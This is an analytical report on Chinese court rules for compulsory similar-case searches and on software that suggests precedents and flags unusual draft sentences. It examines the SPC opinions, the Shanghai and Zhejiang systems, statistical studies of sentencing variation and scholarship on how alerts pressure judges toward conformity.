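The SPC linked the internal procedures in a second set of responsibility opinions, *关于深化司法责任制综合配套改革的实施意见* (2020), issued four days after the Search Opinions. Under Article 9, a search first filters the issues, the judges' meeting then gives advice, and the adjudication committee decides what remains in dispute. This procedure is meant to resolve disagreements within a panel, between panels, and between a panel and its court leaders. The judge must explain the search at the panel's deliberation, at the judges'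 meeting and in the trial report, or prepare a separate search report.

Both sets of opinions keep the rule that leaders may refer a case but not impose a result. The 2018 opinions also let leaders demand a search report or copies of similar judgments in the "four types" of case. A judge whose superior already doubts the planned ruling may therefore have to give that superior evidence of how similar cases are usually decided.

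Article 10 of the 2021 measures sets a similar rule for cases before the SPC itself. If the planned result would conflict with a guiding case or an earlier SPC judgment in a similar case, or would set a new standard, the panel should propose that the judges' meeting discuss it. According to Yuan, judges' meetings and committees are generally very cautious about supporting proposals to distinguish such cases. This may discourage a panel from making one even when it has good reasons.

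The rules are less definite about what happens when a judge neglects to search. The 2020 Search Opinions make the judge in charge responsible for the accuracy of a search but set no penalty for failing to do one. The 2018 responsibility opinions require courts to review the quality of every judge's work and to distinguish defects from unlawful conduct, but they do not state which category a missed search belongs to. In most cases, a missed search would probably lead to a lower appraisal score or a question from a superior.

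### Does every case now need a search?

The SPC opened its Case Database in February 2024 with 3,711 cases. *人民法院案例库上线并向社会开放* (Modern Express 现代快报, 2024) reported that judges "must" search it when hearing cases. The SPC formalized this requirement in the 2024 Database Procedures, which took effect on 8 May, according to *Supreme People's Court, Work Rules for the Development and Operation* (Mok, 2024).

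Article 19 is worded broadly. As translated in *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Working Procedures for the Construction and Operation* (Wininger, 2024), it requires that courts at all levels "shall search" the database when hearing a case and decide with reference to similar cases in it. Unlike the 2020 Search Opinions, it does not list the situations that require a search. *人民法院案例库若干重要问题解读* (2024), by the SPC's case working group, repeats the duty without an exception.

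Finder, in *Update on the People's Court Case Database*, reads the procedures more narrowly, as requiring judges to use the database when they are already searching for similar cases. A judge with a routine case and a clear rule would then still have no duty to search. Zhu and Hong (朱, 洪, 2024), in *长三角区域司法案件类案检索机制的实践路径*, discuss compulsory searches in general rather than the database specifically. They would similarly limit these searches to cases where the rules are missing or unclear, because strict and laborious requirements turn searching into a formality.

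The broad reading fits the text better, and the SPC office that runs the database supports it. The narrower reading may still describe what busy judges do. The difference matters less than it seems, since Article 19 covers one small database and does not itself require a written report. Many searches will find no case close enough to follow.

The database is small partly because Article 4 generally allows no more than two reference cases on the same legal issue. It held 5,216 reference cases on 23 December 2025, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor, while Chinese courts take in millions of new cases a month. At the launch, the SPC claimed that the database already covered the common crimes and types of dispute. About ten months later, Finder searched it for "sexual harassment" and found three cases.

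Finder also asked a number of experienced judges in major cities about the database, though she calls the sample unscientific. All said they would consult it, because they had to and because it helped when they had a similar case. Several complained that it held too few cases in any one area to allow comparison. One found access inconvenient. Another found the summaries too abstract, with too many facts left out, and could not easily trace the original judgments because the database omits party names and case numbers.

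The complaint about missing facts matters for the duty to explain because a judge cannot easily show that a reference case differs from the pending one if the summary leaves out the facts that distinguish them.

Article 21 makes the duty to answer parties stricter for reference cases. If a party or prosecutor relies on a case from the database, the court must respond in the reasoning of its judgment. Under the 2020 Search Opinions, a court could answer orally unless the case was a guiding case. The court may use a reference case's reasoning but may not treat the case as the legal basis of its judgment.

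Article 22 links the database to the appraisal of judges' work. Finder reads this to mean that a judge's use of database cases should count in performance evaluation. This gives judges a reason to follow a reference case, or at least to show that they looked for one. The strength of the incentive depends on how local courts score the use of cases.

The main duties compare as follows.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the judge must write | Who reads it | What follows from neglect |
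|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 responsibility opinions, Article 8 | The panel rejects the majority view of the judges' meeting | Reasons in the case-handling system | Court leaders | No specific penalty; general review and appraisal apply |
| 2020 Search Opinions, Articles 2 and 7 | One of four situations, including unclear law or a leader's demand | A search record in the trial report or a separate report | Colleagues and higher courts, but not the parties | No specific penalty; the judge answers for accuracy |
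| 2020 Search Opinions, Article 10 | A party or prosecutor cites a guiding case | Whether the court referred to it, and why, in the judgment | The parties and any higher court | No specific penalty; a party can raise the point on appeal |
| 2020 responsibility opinions, Article 9 | A case in which the search rules require a search | An account in the trial report or a separate report | The panel, judges' meeting and adjudication committee | No specific penalty; general appraisal applies |
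| 2021 measures, Articles 6 to 10 | One of nine situations in the SPC's own cases | A search record, which goes with the case to any internal discussion | The panel and the SPC's internal bodies | If the panel does not refer a conflicting result, a leader can have the judges' meeting discuss it |
| 2024 Database Procedures, Article 19 | Hearing a case, on the broad reading | Nothing under this article | Not applicable | Use of the database counts in appraisal |
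| 2024 Database Procedures, Article 21 | A party or prosecutor relies on a database case | A response in the judgment's reasoning | The parties and any higher court | A party can raise the point on appeal |

### Departing from a case and departing from a machine

A judge can explain a departure from an earlier case by pointing to a fact that differs or a reason that does not apply, and others can read the case to check the explanation. A bare recommendation, such as a sentence of 36 months, comes without facts or reasons, so a judge who disagrees has little to argue against.

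Under Article 6 of the 2020 Search Opinions, the judge in charge compares the search results with the pending case and decides whether they are similar. A judgment does not count as similar just because a program ranks it first. Zhu and Hong argue that judges must start a search but need not adopt its results.

Software can still influence which cases a judge must address. Article 12 of the Search Opinions directs courts to improve the technology that "pushes" similar cases to judges. A judge may stop searching after finding a similar case at one level, so the order of a program's search results can determine which case the judge relies on and which ones the judge never sees.

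The effect depends on whether judges use these tools. Yuan tried the Shanghai courts' system only a few times because it often suggested too few cases or ones that were not accurate enough, and it ran only on certain computers on the court's internal network. Yuan's last internship ended in May 2022, before the current generation of language models, so newer tools may work better and get more use.

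The search report comes closest to an explanation of why a judge rejected a machine's output. If a judge uses an AI tool for a compulsory search, the report should name the tool, list its results and describe how the judge used them. The file could therefore include a suggestion the judge rejected and the reason. But the judge would be accounting for a search of earlier cases, and the same duty would apply to a search done by hand.

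### One dispute under the rules

Suppose a bookkeeper sues her employer for overtime because she answered clients' messages at home in the evenings. Three judges in a basic-level court hear the case. A program suggests five earlier judgments, four of which awarded overtime.

The judge in charge must search the Case Database if Article 19 is read broadly. The 2020 Search Opinions require a wider search only if one of their triggers applies, for example if courts disagree about evening messages. Nobody has to reply in writing to the program's five suggestions.

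The bookkeeper's lawyer then cites a real reference case, in which an employee sued a Beijing technology company. As Modern Express summarises it, online work outside normal hours counts as overtime if the employee does substantive work that clearly takes up rest time. The panel must now respond in its judgment. If the bookkeeper sent only a few one-line replies a week, the panel can explain that this was not substantive work and reject her claim. In Lu's terms, the panel has then distinguished the case rather than departed from it.

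If a lawyer cites an ordinary judgment from another province, the panel need only answer at the hearing. If the lawyer cites a guiding case, the panel must state in its judgment whether it referred to that case and why.

Now suppose the bookkeeper worked two hours most evenings and the intermediate court above has awarded overtime in such cases. The panel thinks her salary already covers the work. Its judgment would change the higher court's standard, so under the 2018 responsibility opinions the case should go to the judges' meeting or the adjudication committee. The proposal to send it there also makes a search of earlier cases compulsory.

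If the judges' meeting votes for overtime and the panel still disagrees, the panel must record its reasons in the case-handling system and ask the division chief to supervise. The chief cannot order the panel to award overtime but can have the case sent to the adjudication committee, whose decision the panel must carry out. The bookkeeper can read the judgment, including the committee's reasons if it decided the case, but she cannot read the search report.

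The program may have affected all of this by showing the panel the intermediate court's judgments. If it had left them out, and neither the lawyer nor a colleague had mentioned them, the panel might have rejected the claim without knowing it should have referred the case.

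## How do court systems find similar cases and flag unusual judgments?

A program like the one in the bookkeeper's case turns the case file into text, extracts the important facts and ranks earlier cases by how closely they resemble the new one. A program that issues deviation alerts must also estimate the usual outcome of such cases, measure how far the judge's draft differs from it, and compare that difference with a threshold.

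By the end of 2021, 3,256 Chinese courts reportedly had software that suggested similar cases automatically. This figure doesn't show how often judges used the suggestions or how many courts also had deviation alerts.

Published descriptions of systems in Zhejiang and Shanghai explain the steps in some detail. *A full-process intelligent trial system for smart court* (Wei, Kuang and Sun, 2022) proposes a system that covers a case from the first reading of the evidence to the text of the judgment. The team came from Zhejiang University, Alibaba, a state-owned electricity company and Zhejiang's high court.

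Shanghai began building its "digital court" in 2023 with programs that looked for mistakes in judgments, and is now extending it to help judges while they work on a case. The procurement specification for this second phase, *上海“数字法院”（二期）*, is undated but refers to a policy of February 2025. It lists what a supplier must build within twelve months, so it is good evidence of what the courts wanted but not of how well the software works.

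### Reading the file and extracting facts

Much of a case file is scanned pages and photographs, which a program cannot search. The Shanghai system first uses optical character recognition to convert any writing in these images into text. A language model then looks for "elements", meaning facts or legal features that matter to the result. In a dispute over a bank loan, these include the amount borrowed, who pledged property as security and the sum on which overdue interest is charged. The specification calls for more than 1,000 elements across 14 types of case. The program stores each element's name, its value and the passage it came from, so a judge can check the value against the file.

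The courts have processed old cases in the same way. Jia, the president of Shanghai's high court, reports that the city broke down 4.83 million judgments and other rulings from six years, along with complaints and other papers, into more than 1.34 billion data points. Jia admits that some projects meant to reduce judges' work had added to it. With automatic extraction, judges no longer have to type case information into forms, as earlier systems required.

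The Zhejiang system also extracts facts during the hearing. According to Wei and colleagues, it checks whether the evidence is consistent, summarises the disputed points as the parties argue, and suggests questions to the judge. A program that moves through fixed stages produces the procedural questions, and a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) writes the factual ones from what people have just said. The facts available for comparison may therefore depend partly on which questions the software suggested.

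Extracting facts from case files is unreliable because the files are written in ordinary language. *人工智能辅助司法裁判的现实可能与必要限度* (Shuai Yinan 帅奕男, 2020) gives the example of voluntary surrender, which can reduce a sentence. A program easily recognises surrender if the file records that the suspect gave himself up, but it may miss it if the file records that his parents went with him to the police, or that he ran to the station after his sister scolded him. The program would then compare him with offenders who had not surrendered, and a judge who correctly reduced his sentence would look lenient.

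The builders let judges correct the results. Under the Shanghai specification, judges can edit the extracted elements, and the supplier must use their corrections to improve the model's instructions. This should work well for a wrong name or amount, but it will work less well for a fact the program missed, since the judge has to know the file well enough to notice the omission.

### Ranking similar cases

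Shuai explains that suggestion tools match cases by their features rather than by keywords. People label the offender, the act and other features in a set of past cases, and a neural network learns from these labels to find the same features in new files. The program then retrieves the cases whose features are closest. A keyword search for "theft" and "surrender" would return thousands of judgments.

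In Shanghai's design, the program compares the parties' claims, facts and reasons with those of cases in the SPC's national Case Database and gives each case a score. It discards cases that score below 70. Those above 70 that match on the facts, the claims and the disputed points go into a priority list. The judge can sort the results by score, see the matching passages highlighted and view a suggested case beside the pending one. The cut-off is used to filter cases for the judge, not for deviation alerts. The specification does not explain why the courts chose 70 or how each feature is weighted.

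Court staff can also choose some of the suggested cases themselves. Another part of the Shanghai system guides judges through the legal points they must check, and staff can attach a case to a point by hand. The program supplies three cases for a point only if staff have attached none. A few people who maintain the guidance could therefore decide which case every judge in the city sees on a given question.

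A program can match cases that differ in law. Chinese law punishes robbery inside a home more severely, and the category covers both a robber who breaks in to rob and a thief who breaks in to steal but turns violent when caught. According to Shuai, programs struggle to tell the two apart because they match cases by the label and the article of the criminal code. A judge who wants to know how courts treat the thief may receive cases of both kinds.

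The prosecutor's charge can narrow the results too. Before the SPC settled the question, courts disagreed about whether taking virtual property, such as items in an online game, was theft or a computer crime. If the prosecutor charged theft, the tools suggested theft cases and left out computer-crime cases, and vice versa. A judge who had to choose between the two offences therefore saw only cases that matched the prosecutor's charge.

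Judges who use these tools have raised broader complaints. Writing from a district court in Shanghai, Xiao, Ji and Niu (肖, 及, 牛, 2024), in *从经验理性到数字理性*, find problems with the underlying data, information processing, control of algorithms and how judges use the suggested cases. They want suggestion platforms to rely mainly on the SPC's Case Database, rank cases by a map of the elements in each type of dispute, and add deviation alerts modelled on specific situations.

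The Case Database is better suited to finding cases to follow than to flagging unusual judgments. Its cases are officially approved, so a judge can follow one with some confidence. But it generally holds at most two cases on a legal issue, which is too few to calculate a usual outcome. A program needs a large number of ordinary judgments to do that, including bad ones.

### Estimating the usual outcome

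The simplest method is to average the results of the cases that the program retrieved. A more refined method is regression, which estimates how much each fact adds to or subtracts from a sentence when the other facts stay the same. The 206 System, Shanghai's older tool for criminal cases, uses a model built from 300,000 theft cases across the country, according to Shuai. The model suggests a sentence based on the criminal act and the offender's state of mind and conduct before and after the offence.

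Shanghai's newer sentencing tool starts from the official guidelines instead. For three offences (dangerous driving, obstructing officials and assaulting police officers), it is meant to calculate a base sentence from the main facts, adjust it for factors such as surrender or a previous conviction, and produce a recommended range. It also compares the result with the prosecutor's proposal. The judge can change the inputs and see how the recommendation changes, which makes it fairly easy to understand why the tool recommends a given sentence.

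The Zhejiang system combines rules with learning from past cases. Wei and colleagues express legal knowledge in first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "if a loan has these features, this consequence follows". They build these statements into the neural network that predicts the judgment. The rules should keep the network from predicting results that the law excludes, but they help less where the law allows a range, as it does for most criminal sentences. The system also generates the text of a judgment.

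To tell whether a sentence is unusually harsh or lenient, a court needs to know how widely sentences in similar cases normally spread around the average, as well as the sentence a model predicts. Wu Yuhao's (吴雨豪) *量刑自由裁量权的边界* (2021) illustrates this with the legal scholar Bai Jianjun's work on fatal traffic offences. For drivers who bore full responsibility for one death and fled, Bai's model predicted 1,036 days in prison. Actual sentences in such cases included one of about 510 days and another of about 1,530.

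### Measuring the distance and setting the threshold

The standard deviation measures that spread. When results follow the familiar bell curve, about 68% of them lie within one standard deviation of the average and about 95% within two. A program can therefore express how unusual a draft is with a simple formula:

distance = (draft sentence − average sentence) ÷ standard deviation

Someone must then decide how large a distance should trigger an alert. A court can use statistics to work out how many drafts a threshold will flag, but not to decide how much disagreement between judges is acceptable.

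Shuai reports a different rule, citing a press interview with He Fan, an official in the SPC's judicial reform office. The program issues an alert if a judgment differs markedly from 85% of similar judgments by the same court and the courts above it. If the program found 20 similar judgments, the new one would have to differ markedly from 17 of them. The rule is easy to explain to a judge, but it doesn't define how large a difference is "marked" or how similar the cases must be.

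Most of Shanghai's alert models check for a particular mistake or risk, and many involve no statistical distance. The specification requires 160 models, 95 to make courts apply the law uniformly and 65 to pass on information from other cases and databases. One model flags criminal judgments that leave out a required fine, and another flags prison terms that do not count time already spent in custody. A third flags awards that exceed the limit of compulsory car insurance because several victims of one accident sued separately. A judge can usually tell from the file and the statute whether such an alert is right.

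Eleven of the 160 concern consistency in criminal penalties, including fines for fraud, sentences for dangerous driving and the use of suspended sentences in assault cases. In these areas, two judges can reach different results without either making a mistake. According to the specification, "digital rules" will correct sentencing deviation, but it gives no numerical threshold and does not state whether a rule comes from official guidance or past results.

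Courts can also monitor people other than judges. Jia reports that Shanghai's data showed a few legal representatives whose clients received suspended sentences far more often than normal, which the courts treated as a sign of possible corruption. The system put these representatives on a watch list and now alerts court leaders to their cases.

### An invented theft case

In an invented example, a judge drafts a sentence of 16 months for a man who stole a laptop and some jewellery. The program finds 200 thefts of goods of similar value, with an average sentence of 10 months and a standard deviation of 2 months. The draft sentence is 6 months, or 3 standard deviations, above the average, so the program flags it if its threshold is 2 standard deviations.

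But the man had broken into a family's home at night, and the program had missed this. The few thefts among the 200 that involved a break-in had an average sentence of 15 months, again with a standard deviation of 2. Compared with these cases, the same draft is 1 month above the average, or half a standard deviation, so it passes.

The court could also compare the draft with a wider group. If sentences for thefts of similar value across the province average 12 months, with a standard deviation of 4 months because local practices differ, the draft sentence is 1 standard deviation from the average.

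| Comparison group | Average (months) | Standard deviation (months) | Distance of the 16-month draft | Alert at a threshold of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts of similar value in the same court | 10 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| The same thefts, with a break-in at a home | 15 | 2 | 0.5 | No |
| Thefts of similar value in the province | 12 | 4 | 1 | No |

Every row uses the same draft, formula and threshold, so only the choice of comparison cases determines whether the sentence counts as a deviation. An alert of "3 standard deviations" depends on an earlier decision that a break-in does not matter, or on a failure to notice one, even though it looks like a measurement.

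In an ordinary search for similar cases, the judge in charge has to decide whether a break-in matters legally. In a program that calculates deviations, that decision is built in beforehand and applied to thousands of cases at once, and it may be hard to see in the alert.

More detailed matching makes the grouped cases more alike but leaves fewer of them. If the program also required the same time of day, kind of goods and criminal record, it might find only four cases, too few for their average to show what is usual. One Shanghai function avoids much of this difficulty by comparing series of cases that have the same parties and type of claim but went to different judges. An inconsistency is much easier to establish when one judge rules for a landlord and another rules against the same landlord on the same contract terms.

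### What two studies of real sentences found

Wu tested the idea on 47,655 sentences from Beijing's basic-level courts between 2014 and 2020. The cases involved 340 presiding judges and covered theft, fraud, intentional injury, robbery and traffic offences. Wu limited the sample to one city and one level of court so that a judge wouldn't look unusual merely because local guidelines or crime problems differed from those elsewhere.

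Wu first measured how much of the variation in sentences was associated with which judge heard the case. A multilevel model divides the total variance (the average squared distance from the mean) into differences between judges and differences among cases heard by the same judge. For theft, these were 18.08 and 214.20, so differences between judges made up 7.8% of the total. The share was 5.3% for traffic offences, 6.1% for fraud, 7.0% for robbery and 11.3% for intentional injury. Wu suggests that judges have the most discretion in injury cases because these involve quarrels, provocation and the victim's own fault, which people weigh differently.

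These percentages are shares of the variance in sentences, so a 10% difference does not mean about four months on a three-year sentence, although Wu illustrates it that way. The square root of the variance between judges is a more useful measure, at about 4.3 months for theft and 11 months for fraud. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average would add roughly that much to a sentence.

Even this may partly reflect the cases each judge received. Courts assign most but not all cases at random, and Wu describes controlling for facts such as the sum stolen or whether the defendant surrendered only in the next part of the analysis. The 5 to 11% is probably best taken as a rough measure of how much sentences differ between judges, not as the exact effect of replacing one judge with another.

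Wu then used regression to compare each judge's average with the average for all judges, after allowing for the recorded facts. Wu calls the overall pattern the judges' "collective experience". Depending on the offence, 22 to 28% of judges were at least one standard deviation from this pattern, and 6 to 9% were at least two. Wu treats the choice between these thresholds as a matter of policy and considers the lower one suitable for a court system that wants to restrict discretion. Seventy-three judges were beyond one standard deviation for two or more offences, and five of them were for four or more. Wu considers these judges the most in need of correction, since an unusual view of a single offence could not explain their results.

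The threshold for flagging a judge depends on the standard deviation, which is calculated from the differences among the judges themselves. If all of them became more consistent, the standard deviation would shrink, and the program would still flag some judges, but for smaller differences.

Some judges may also have been flagged by chance. The robbery data contained only about 11 sentences per judge, so a few odd cases could shift an average considerably. In cases heard by a panel, Wu attributed the sentence to the presiding judge, although the other members also had votes. Wu included only defendants sentenced to fixed-term imprisonment, which would have excluded cases where a lenient judge imposed a lighter type of penalty.

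Wu's method scores a judge's record, so a court could use it to appraise judges but not to warn a judge that a particular draft is unusual. *人工智能辅助法官决策研究*, a study of AI support for sentencing, looks at individual judgments. It used 460,486 criminal judgments from 2018, covering 62 charges. The researchers built four neural networks to predict the sentence from a judgment's text, and mainly used a type called long short-term memory, which reads words in order and keeps information from earlier in the passage. They then subtracted the predicted sentence from the actual one.

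To compare charges, the researchers divided the median size of the network's error by the median sentence for each charge. A charge with a median sentence of 20 months and a median error of 4 months would have an index of 0.2. The highest scores were for dealing in obscene material for profit, harbouring offenders and misappropriating company funds. The researchers concluded that these charges were the most prone to sentencing deviation.

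A high score can have other causes. The network may predict a charge badly because judges disagree, because it was trained on few examples or because the judgments omit facts that the judges considered. The researchers examined misappropriation more closely and found the expected effects for confession and the amount taken, but an unexpected one for money used in business. They also asked legal experts to assess two of the flagged judgments. Two cases can show that the method sometimes finds something worth checking, but are too few to estimate how often it raises false alarms.

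A subtler problem is that the network's input included the court's own reasoning as well as the facts it had found. Suppose a harsh judge describes a minor offence as "especially serious" and imposes a long sentence. Because the network has learned to associate those words with long sentences, it predicts one and finds no deviation. It is therefore less likely to flag a sentence based on unusual reasoning than one that does not fit the court's reasoning.

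### Missing judgments and old mistakes

Both studies used China Judgments Online, the public database, which does not contain every judgment. Wu also had to exclude judgments whose text the courts had withheld. If courts withhold unusual or sensitive cases more often than routine ones, published judgments will look more uniform than judgments as a whole, and a defensible judgment in an unusual case may seem further from the norm than it is. A court's internal system can avoid much of this problem by using the court's own archive. But one city's archive cannot show whether judgments there differ from those in the rest of the country.

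A complete archive would still contain judgments that courts would not want to repeat. Shuai points out that criminal policy has changed over time and varied between regions, so cases that look the same may have received very different sentences. Such cases will distort what the software learns unless experts identify and remove them. Someone must therefore decide which past judgments reflected the policies of their time, and a court may be reluctant to declare its own judgments unsound.

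Wu defends the use of past practice as a standard. Sentencing guidelines let judges increase a repeat offender's sentence by 10 to 40%. If public safety improves and most judges move towards 10%, a judge who still adds 40% obeys the guidelines, but the sentence no longer fits present conditions. On this view, the average reflects knowledge that the written rules don't yet include.

The argument is plausible where many judges have adjusted independently to something they all observe, but weaker where they share a habit or copy one another. If most judges overlook a fact that should reduce a sentence, the one who notices it becomes the outlier, as does the first judge to move from 40% towards 10%. Alerts could make this worse over time, because when judges change their judgments to avoid an alert, those judgments enter the data and narrow the range that counts as normal.

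Shanghai's main safeguard is testing. According to Jia, a judge who proposes an alert must first try it on old cases from their own court. Staff examine every case it flags and adjust the rule until it is accurate enough, then repeat the process with cases from the whole city. The alert then runs in the live system, and the judges who receive it report whether it helped. If it appears too often, seldom helps or never appears, its developers must improve or withdraw it. By June 2024, the city's courts had proposed more than 6,000 uses, built 1,390 models, put over 590 into wider use and embedded over 320 in their systems.

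These figures suggest that the courts reject or hold back many proposals. However, Jia does not state how accurate a model must be, and checking the flagged cases reveals false alarms but not the errors the program missed. The testing also works better for some alerts than others. Staff can tell for certain that a judgment failed to count time in custody, but when an alert concerns the length of a sentence, they have to rely on their own sense of what is normal, which comes from the same past practice as the model.

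Feedback from judges may also fail to identify bad alerts. Judges can report that an alert did not help, and enough such reports should lead to its removal. But a judge who thinks an alert is wrong may still find it easier to change the draft judgment if they expect the division chief to ask about the case, and the developers would then count the alert as a success.

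## What must a judge do after a draft judgment is flagged?

No published national rule requires judges to explain in writing why they dismissed a software alert. But a court leader who sees the alert can question the judge about the case, and can sometimes delay the judgment in the meantime. One researcher reports that judges have to justify deviations to their leaders before they can proceed. What a judge must do after an alert therefore depends largely on who else receives it and how that person responds.

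### From the alert to the court leader

In the invented theft case, a draft sentence of 16 months set off an alert because the program had missed the break-in. Suppose the judge checks the file, sees the mistake and wants to keep the sentence.

The 2022 Opinions treat AI output only as a reference and do not require anyone to respond to an alert. The 2018 responsibility opinions do not require a response either. Under Article 11 of the 2018 opinions, courts are to use smart warnings to monitor deviations in the conduct and results of trials. Under Article 12, they are to build systems that automatically block irregular operations and warn of risks as they arise. Neither article defines "deviation" or "irregular operation" or mentions written reasons.

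Local software determines whether the division chief also sees the alert. Fan's study of court management describes platforms that attach guidance to specific steps in a case. If a judge departs from the guidance, the system issues a warning and sends court leaders a request to intervene. The guidance can go beyond the law. One court based its standard answers partly on legislation and partly on senior judges' experience, so its software could flag a judge for departing from colleagues' habits.

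A chief who receives an alert has good reason to act on it. Under Article 13 of the 2018 opinions, leaders who neglect their supervisory duties are held responsible, while supervision within their listed powers does not count as improper interference. If the system keeps a record of the alert, ignoring it is riskier for the chief than asking about the case.

The chief can treat the alert as a sign of possible conflict with similar judgments, which would make the theft one of the "four types" of case open to closer supervision. Finder and Papagianneas, in *Guidance on the Special Handling of Four Types of Cases*, describe all four types as politically or socially sensitive. But a statistical alert can bring an ordinary theft under the same powers even though it is neither.

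Under Article 14, the chief may then tell the judge to report on the case by a set date and to supply similar judgments. The article does not require the report to mention the alert, but a judge could hardly answer the chief without explaining why the alert was wrong. The chief must record the intervention on the platform. If the judge does not send the case to the judges' meeting or the adjudication committee when the chief asks, the system is supposed to alert the leaders again.

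In the burglary case, the judge can easily explain the departure by pointing to the page that describes the break-in. Explaining is much harder if the program's facts are right and the judge just thinks past sentences were too lenient. The judge must then tell a supervisor that the court has been getting these cases wrong, perhaps including some the supervisor reviewed.

Under these national rules, an alert alone does not stop a judgment. A leader's review can, because the court cannot print a judgment under review until the leader approves it. The same alert could therefore have no effect on one judgment but delay another for weeks while the judge and the chief argue about it.

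No known local court rule or system manual requires a written reason for dismissing an alert. Such a requirement may well exist, since courts use different software and often keep its instructions internal.

### What the Shanghai software is meant to hold up

The Shanghai specification describes in more detail how one planned system is supposed to handle alerts. The consequences vary considerably by type of alert.

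| Planned alert | Who receives it | What the recipient can do | What it holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky wording in a document about to go to the parties | The judge | Correct the wording, or ignore the alert and send the document | Delivery, for up to 24 hours if the judge does not respond |
| A former court employee acting as a lawyer, most serious level | The judge and supervisory staff | Not specified | Assignment of the case |
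| The same, middle level | The judge and supervisory staff | Check the facts and confirm whether the lawyer may act | Not specified |
| A payment of money held by the court to someone outside the case | The judge and the official who approves payments | Check the papers and decide on approval | The payment, pending approval |
| A case close to its time limit or past it | The judge | Open the details | Nothing |

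The wording alert is the clearest example of a warning that a judge can dismiss. A program checks the document before the court delivers it. If the program finds a problem, it pauses delivery and suggests a correction, which the judge can accept or ignore. Delivery goes ahead if the program produces no result within two hours, or if the judge does nothing for 24 hours after an alert. The design does not require the judge to give a reason or get a supervisor's approval.

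The alert about former court employees is much stricter. It enforces conflict-of-interest rules, including a two-year ban on former court staff appearing as lawyers. At the most serious level, it stops the court from assigning the case. The system also compiles these alerts by department, person and level of risk, so supervisors can see patterns across cases as well as individual warnings.

The specification is vaguer about the models meant to make judgments consistent. An on-screen assistant shows the judge how many alerts are "not yet answered" and provides a link to deal with them. The specification does not define an answer, which could be a click, a correction or a sentence of explanation. A separate overview of each case summarises its alerts, so an alert that the judge dismissed might remain visible to anyone who later opened the overview, though the specification does not state who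 could open it.

One tool, which guides judges through the legal points in a case, lets them record disagreement with its advice. They can give the advice a thumbs-down, choose the type of problem, add a comment and attach a marked screenshot. The comment is optional and is meant to help staff improve the software, not to defend the judge's decision to a superior.

### What Luo reports from the courts

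In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (March 2026), Jiajun Luo, a legal scholar at New York University, describes a stricter practice than either the national rules or the Shanghai design. Luo reports that alerts appear when a draft diverges from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and that some platforms also propose corrections. Judges "must justify deviations to court leadership before proceeding", which Luo thinks creates a presumption against independent reasoning.

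This is close to the 2022 newspaper claim, but here the judge explains the deviation to a court leader, and Luo does not say whether the explanation must be in writing. It is also unclear whether the requirement comes from a local rule, the software or the habits of division chiefs, and what happens if a leader rejects the explanation.

The evidence is hard to assess because Luo's account is a short blog post based on a workshop paper. Luo gives the methods as "fieldwork and document analysis", without the dates, the number of courts or interviews, or how Luo chose them. Luo quotes an unnamed provincial high court on a move from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person", and judges at a court in Jiangsu who said their platform offered "multiple-choice justice", but those judges were describing software that drafts judgments. Luo does not link the statement about justifying deviations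 to any particular court.

Luo's report is therefore reasonable evidence that some judges need their leaders' approval for deviations, but it cannot show how many do. A local court could add this step without contradicting the national rules.

Svetlicinii, who teaches law in Macau, made a similar claim in December 2022, soon after the SPC issued its Opinions. In *Integrating artificial intelligence in the justice system*, a favourable commentary for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Svetlicinii wrote that an inconsistency warning "would require the judge to provide additional explanations". The Opinions contain no such requirement, and the commentary cites no other source for it. Svetlicinii seems to have expected the software to work this way.

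Two of Fan's studies from 2024 support part of Luo's account. They describe software that compares a judgment with a model built from similar cases and alerts leaders when the two differ greatly, so that they can supervise. But both studies rely on the same 2021 article by the legal scholar Zhang Weiping, so they should not count as separate confirmation. Neither reports that the judge must justify the difference before continuing, and Luo is the only direct source for that step.

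### Supervisors whom judges cannot see

In *被敞视的法官*, a study of how digital courts expose judges to view, Fan argues that an alert may influence judges even if it never appears.

Under the older system, leaders approved drafts before the court issued them or appraised the judge's work afterwards. They relied on documents the judge had prepared, which usually gave conclusions without explaining how the judge had reached them. Much of the work took place in offices and meeting rooms that few people could enter.

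Judges and supervisors now use the same platform. A supervisor can see which cases a judge has, what stage each has reached, what the judge did at that stage and how far this departs from a preset standard. The judge cannot see what the supervisor is doing. Fan compares this to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which a guard in a central tower could see every cell but the prisoners could not see the guard. The philosopher Michel Foucault used the design to explain why people who might be under observation start to police themselves. According to Fan, judges do this even when no supervisor is looking, because they know that one could look at any time and that the platform keeps a record.

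Courts call one version of this "silent" management. Nothing appears on the screen while the judge's work meets the preset standards, and the system intervenes only if the judge breaks a rule or seriously risks doing so. The intermediate court in Taizhou, Zhejiang, uses 60 risk indicators in seven groups, with red, yellow and blue warnings. A judge who sees no warning knows only that the work is within the accepted range, and the simplest way to avoid attention is to keep it there.

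Fan argues that appraisal gives judges a stronger reason to keep to the formal standards, because those who do finish more cases and score better.

Fan calls the result formal uniformity, meaning that judgments resemble each other because of supervision, appraisal and the disadvantages of standing out. Fan contrasts this with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of coherence, in which the same principles justify the results of different cases. Coherence may require a judge to follow the usual approach in one case and abandon it in another. If the judge in the theft case cut the sentence to 12 months to clear the alert, the sentence would look more uniform, but only because it resembled sentences for thefts without a break-in.

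Fan also thinks this kind of supervision weakens the responsibility it is meant to strengthen, because judges answer for more of what they do but have less reason to work out what the law requires in a new situation. Courts may then lose the chance to develop the law by letting judges try different solutions and seeing which ones others adopt.

The argument is plausible, but Fan bases it on policy documents, accounts by the courts and social theory. The study does not include interviews with judges or compare judgments from before and after courts introduced alerts, so it cannot show how large the effect is.

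Fan's interviews for the study of court management give some reason for doubt. Besides the manager who considered the financial rewards almost worthless, several managers told Fan they often could not explain what the performance data meant for a judge's handling of cases. Judges may worry less about supervisors who cannot interpret the data. But the threat of losing a judicial post, or of lifelong liability for a wrong decision, could still matter much more than a small bonus.

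Judges may also respond to an alert by referring the case to the adjudication committee instead of changing the result themselves. Fan notes that panels sometimes refer cases to share or avoid responsibility, and an alert could encourage this by giving a nervous panel a good reason.

### The official case for alerts

The official defence starts from the power that individual judges gained in the reforms of the 2010s. The SPC's 2015 opinions on judicial responsibility gave judges the right to express independent views on the facts and the law. The opinions described the power to judge as the core of the system, with supervision and management as safeguards.

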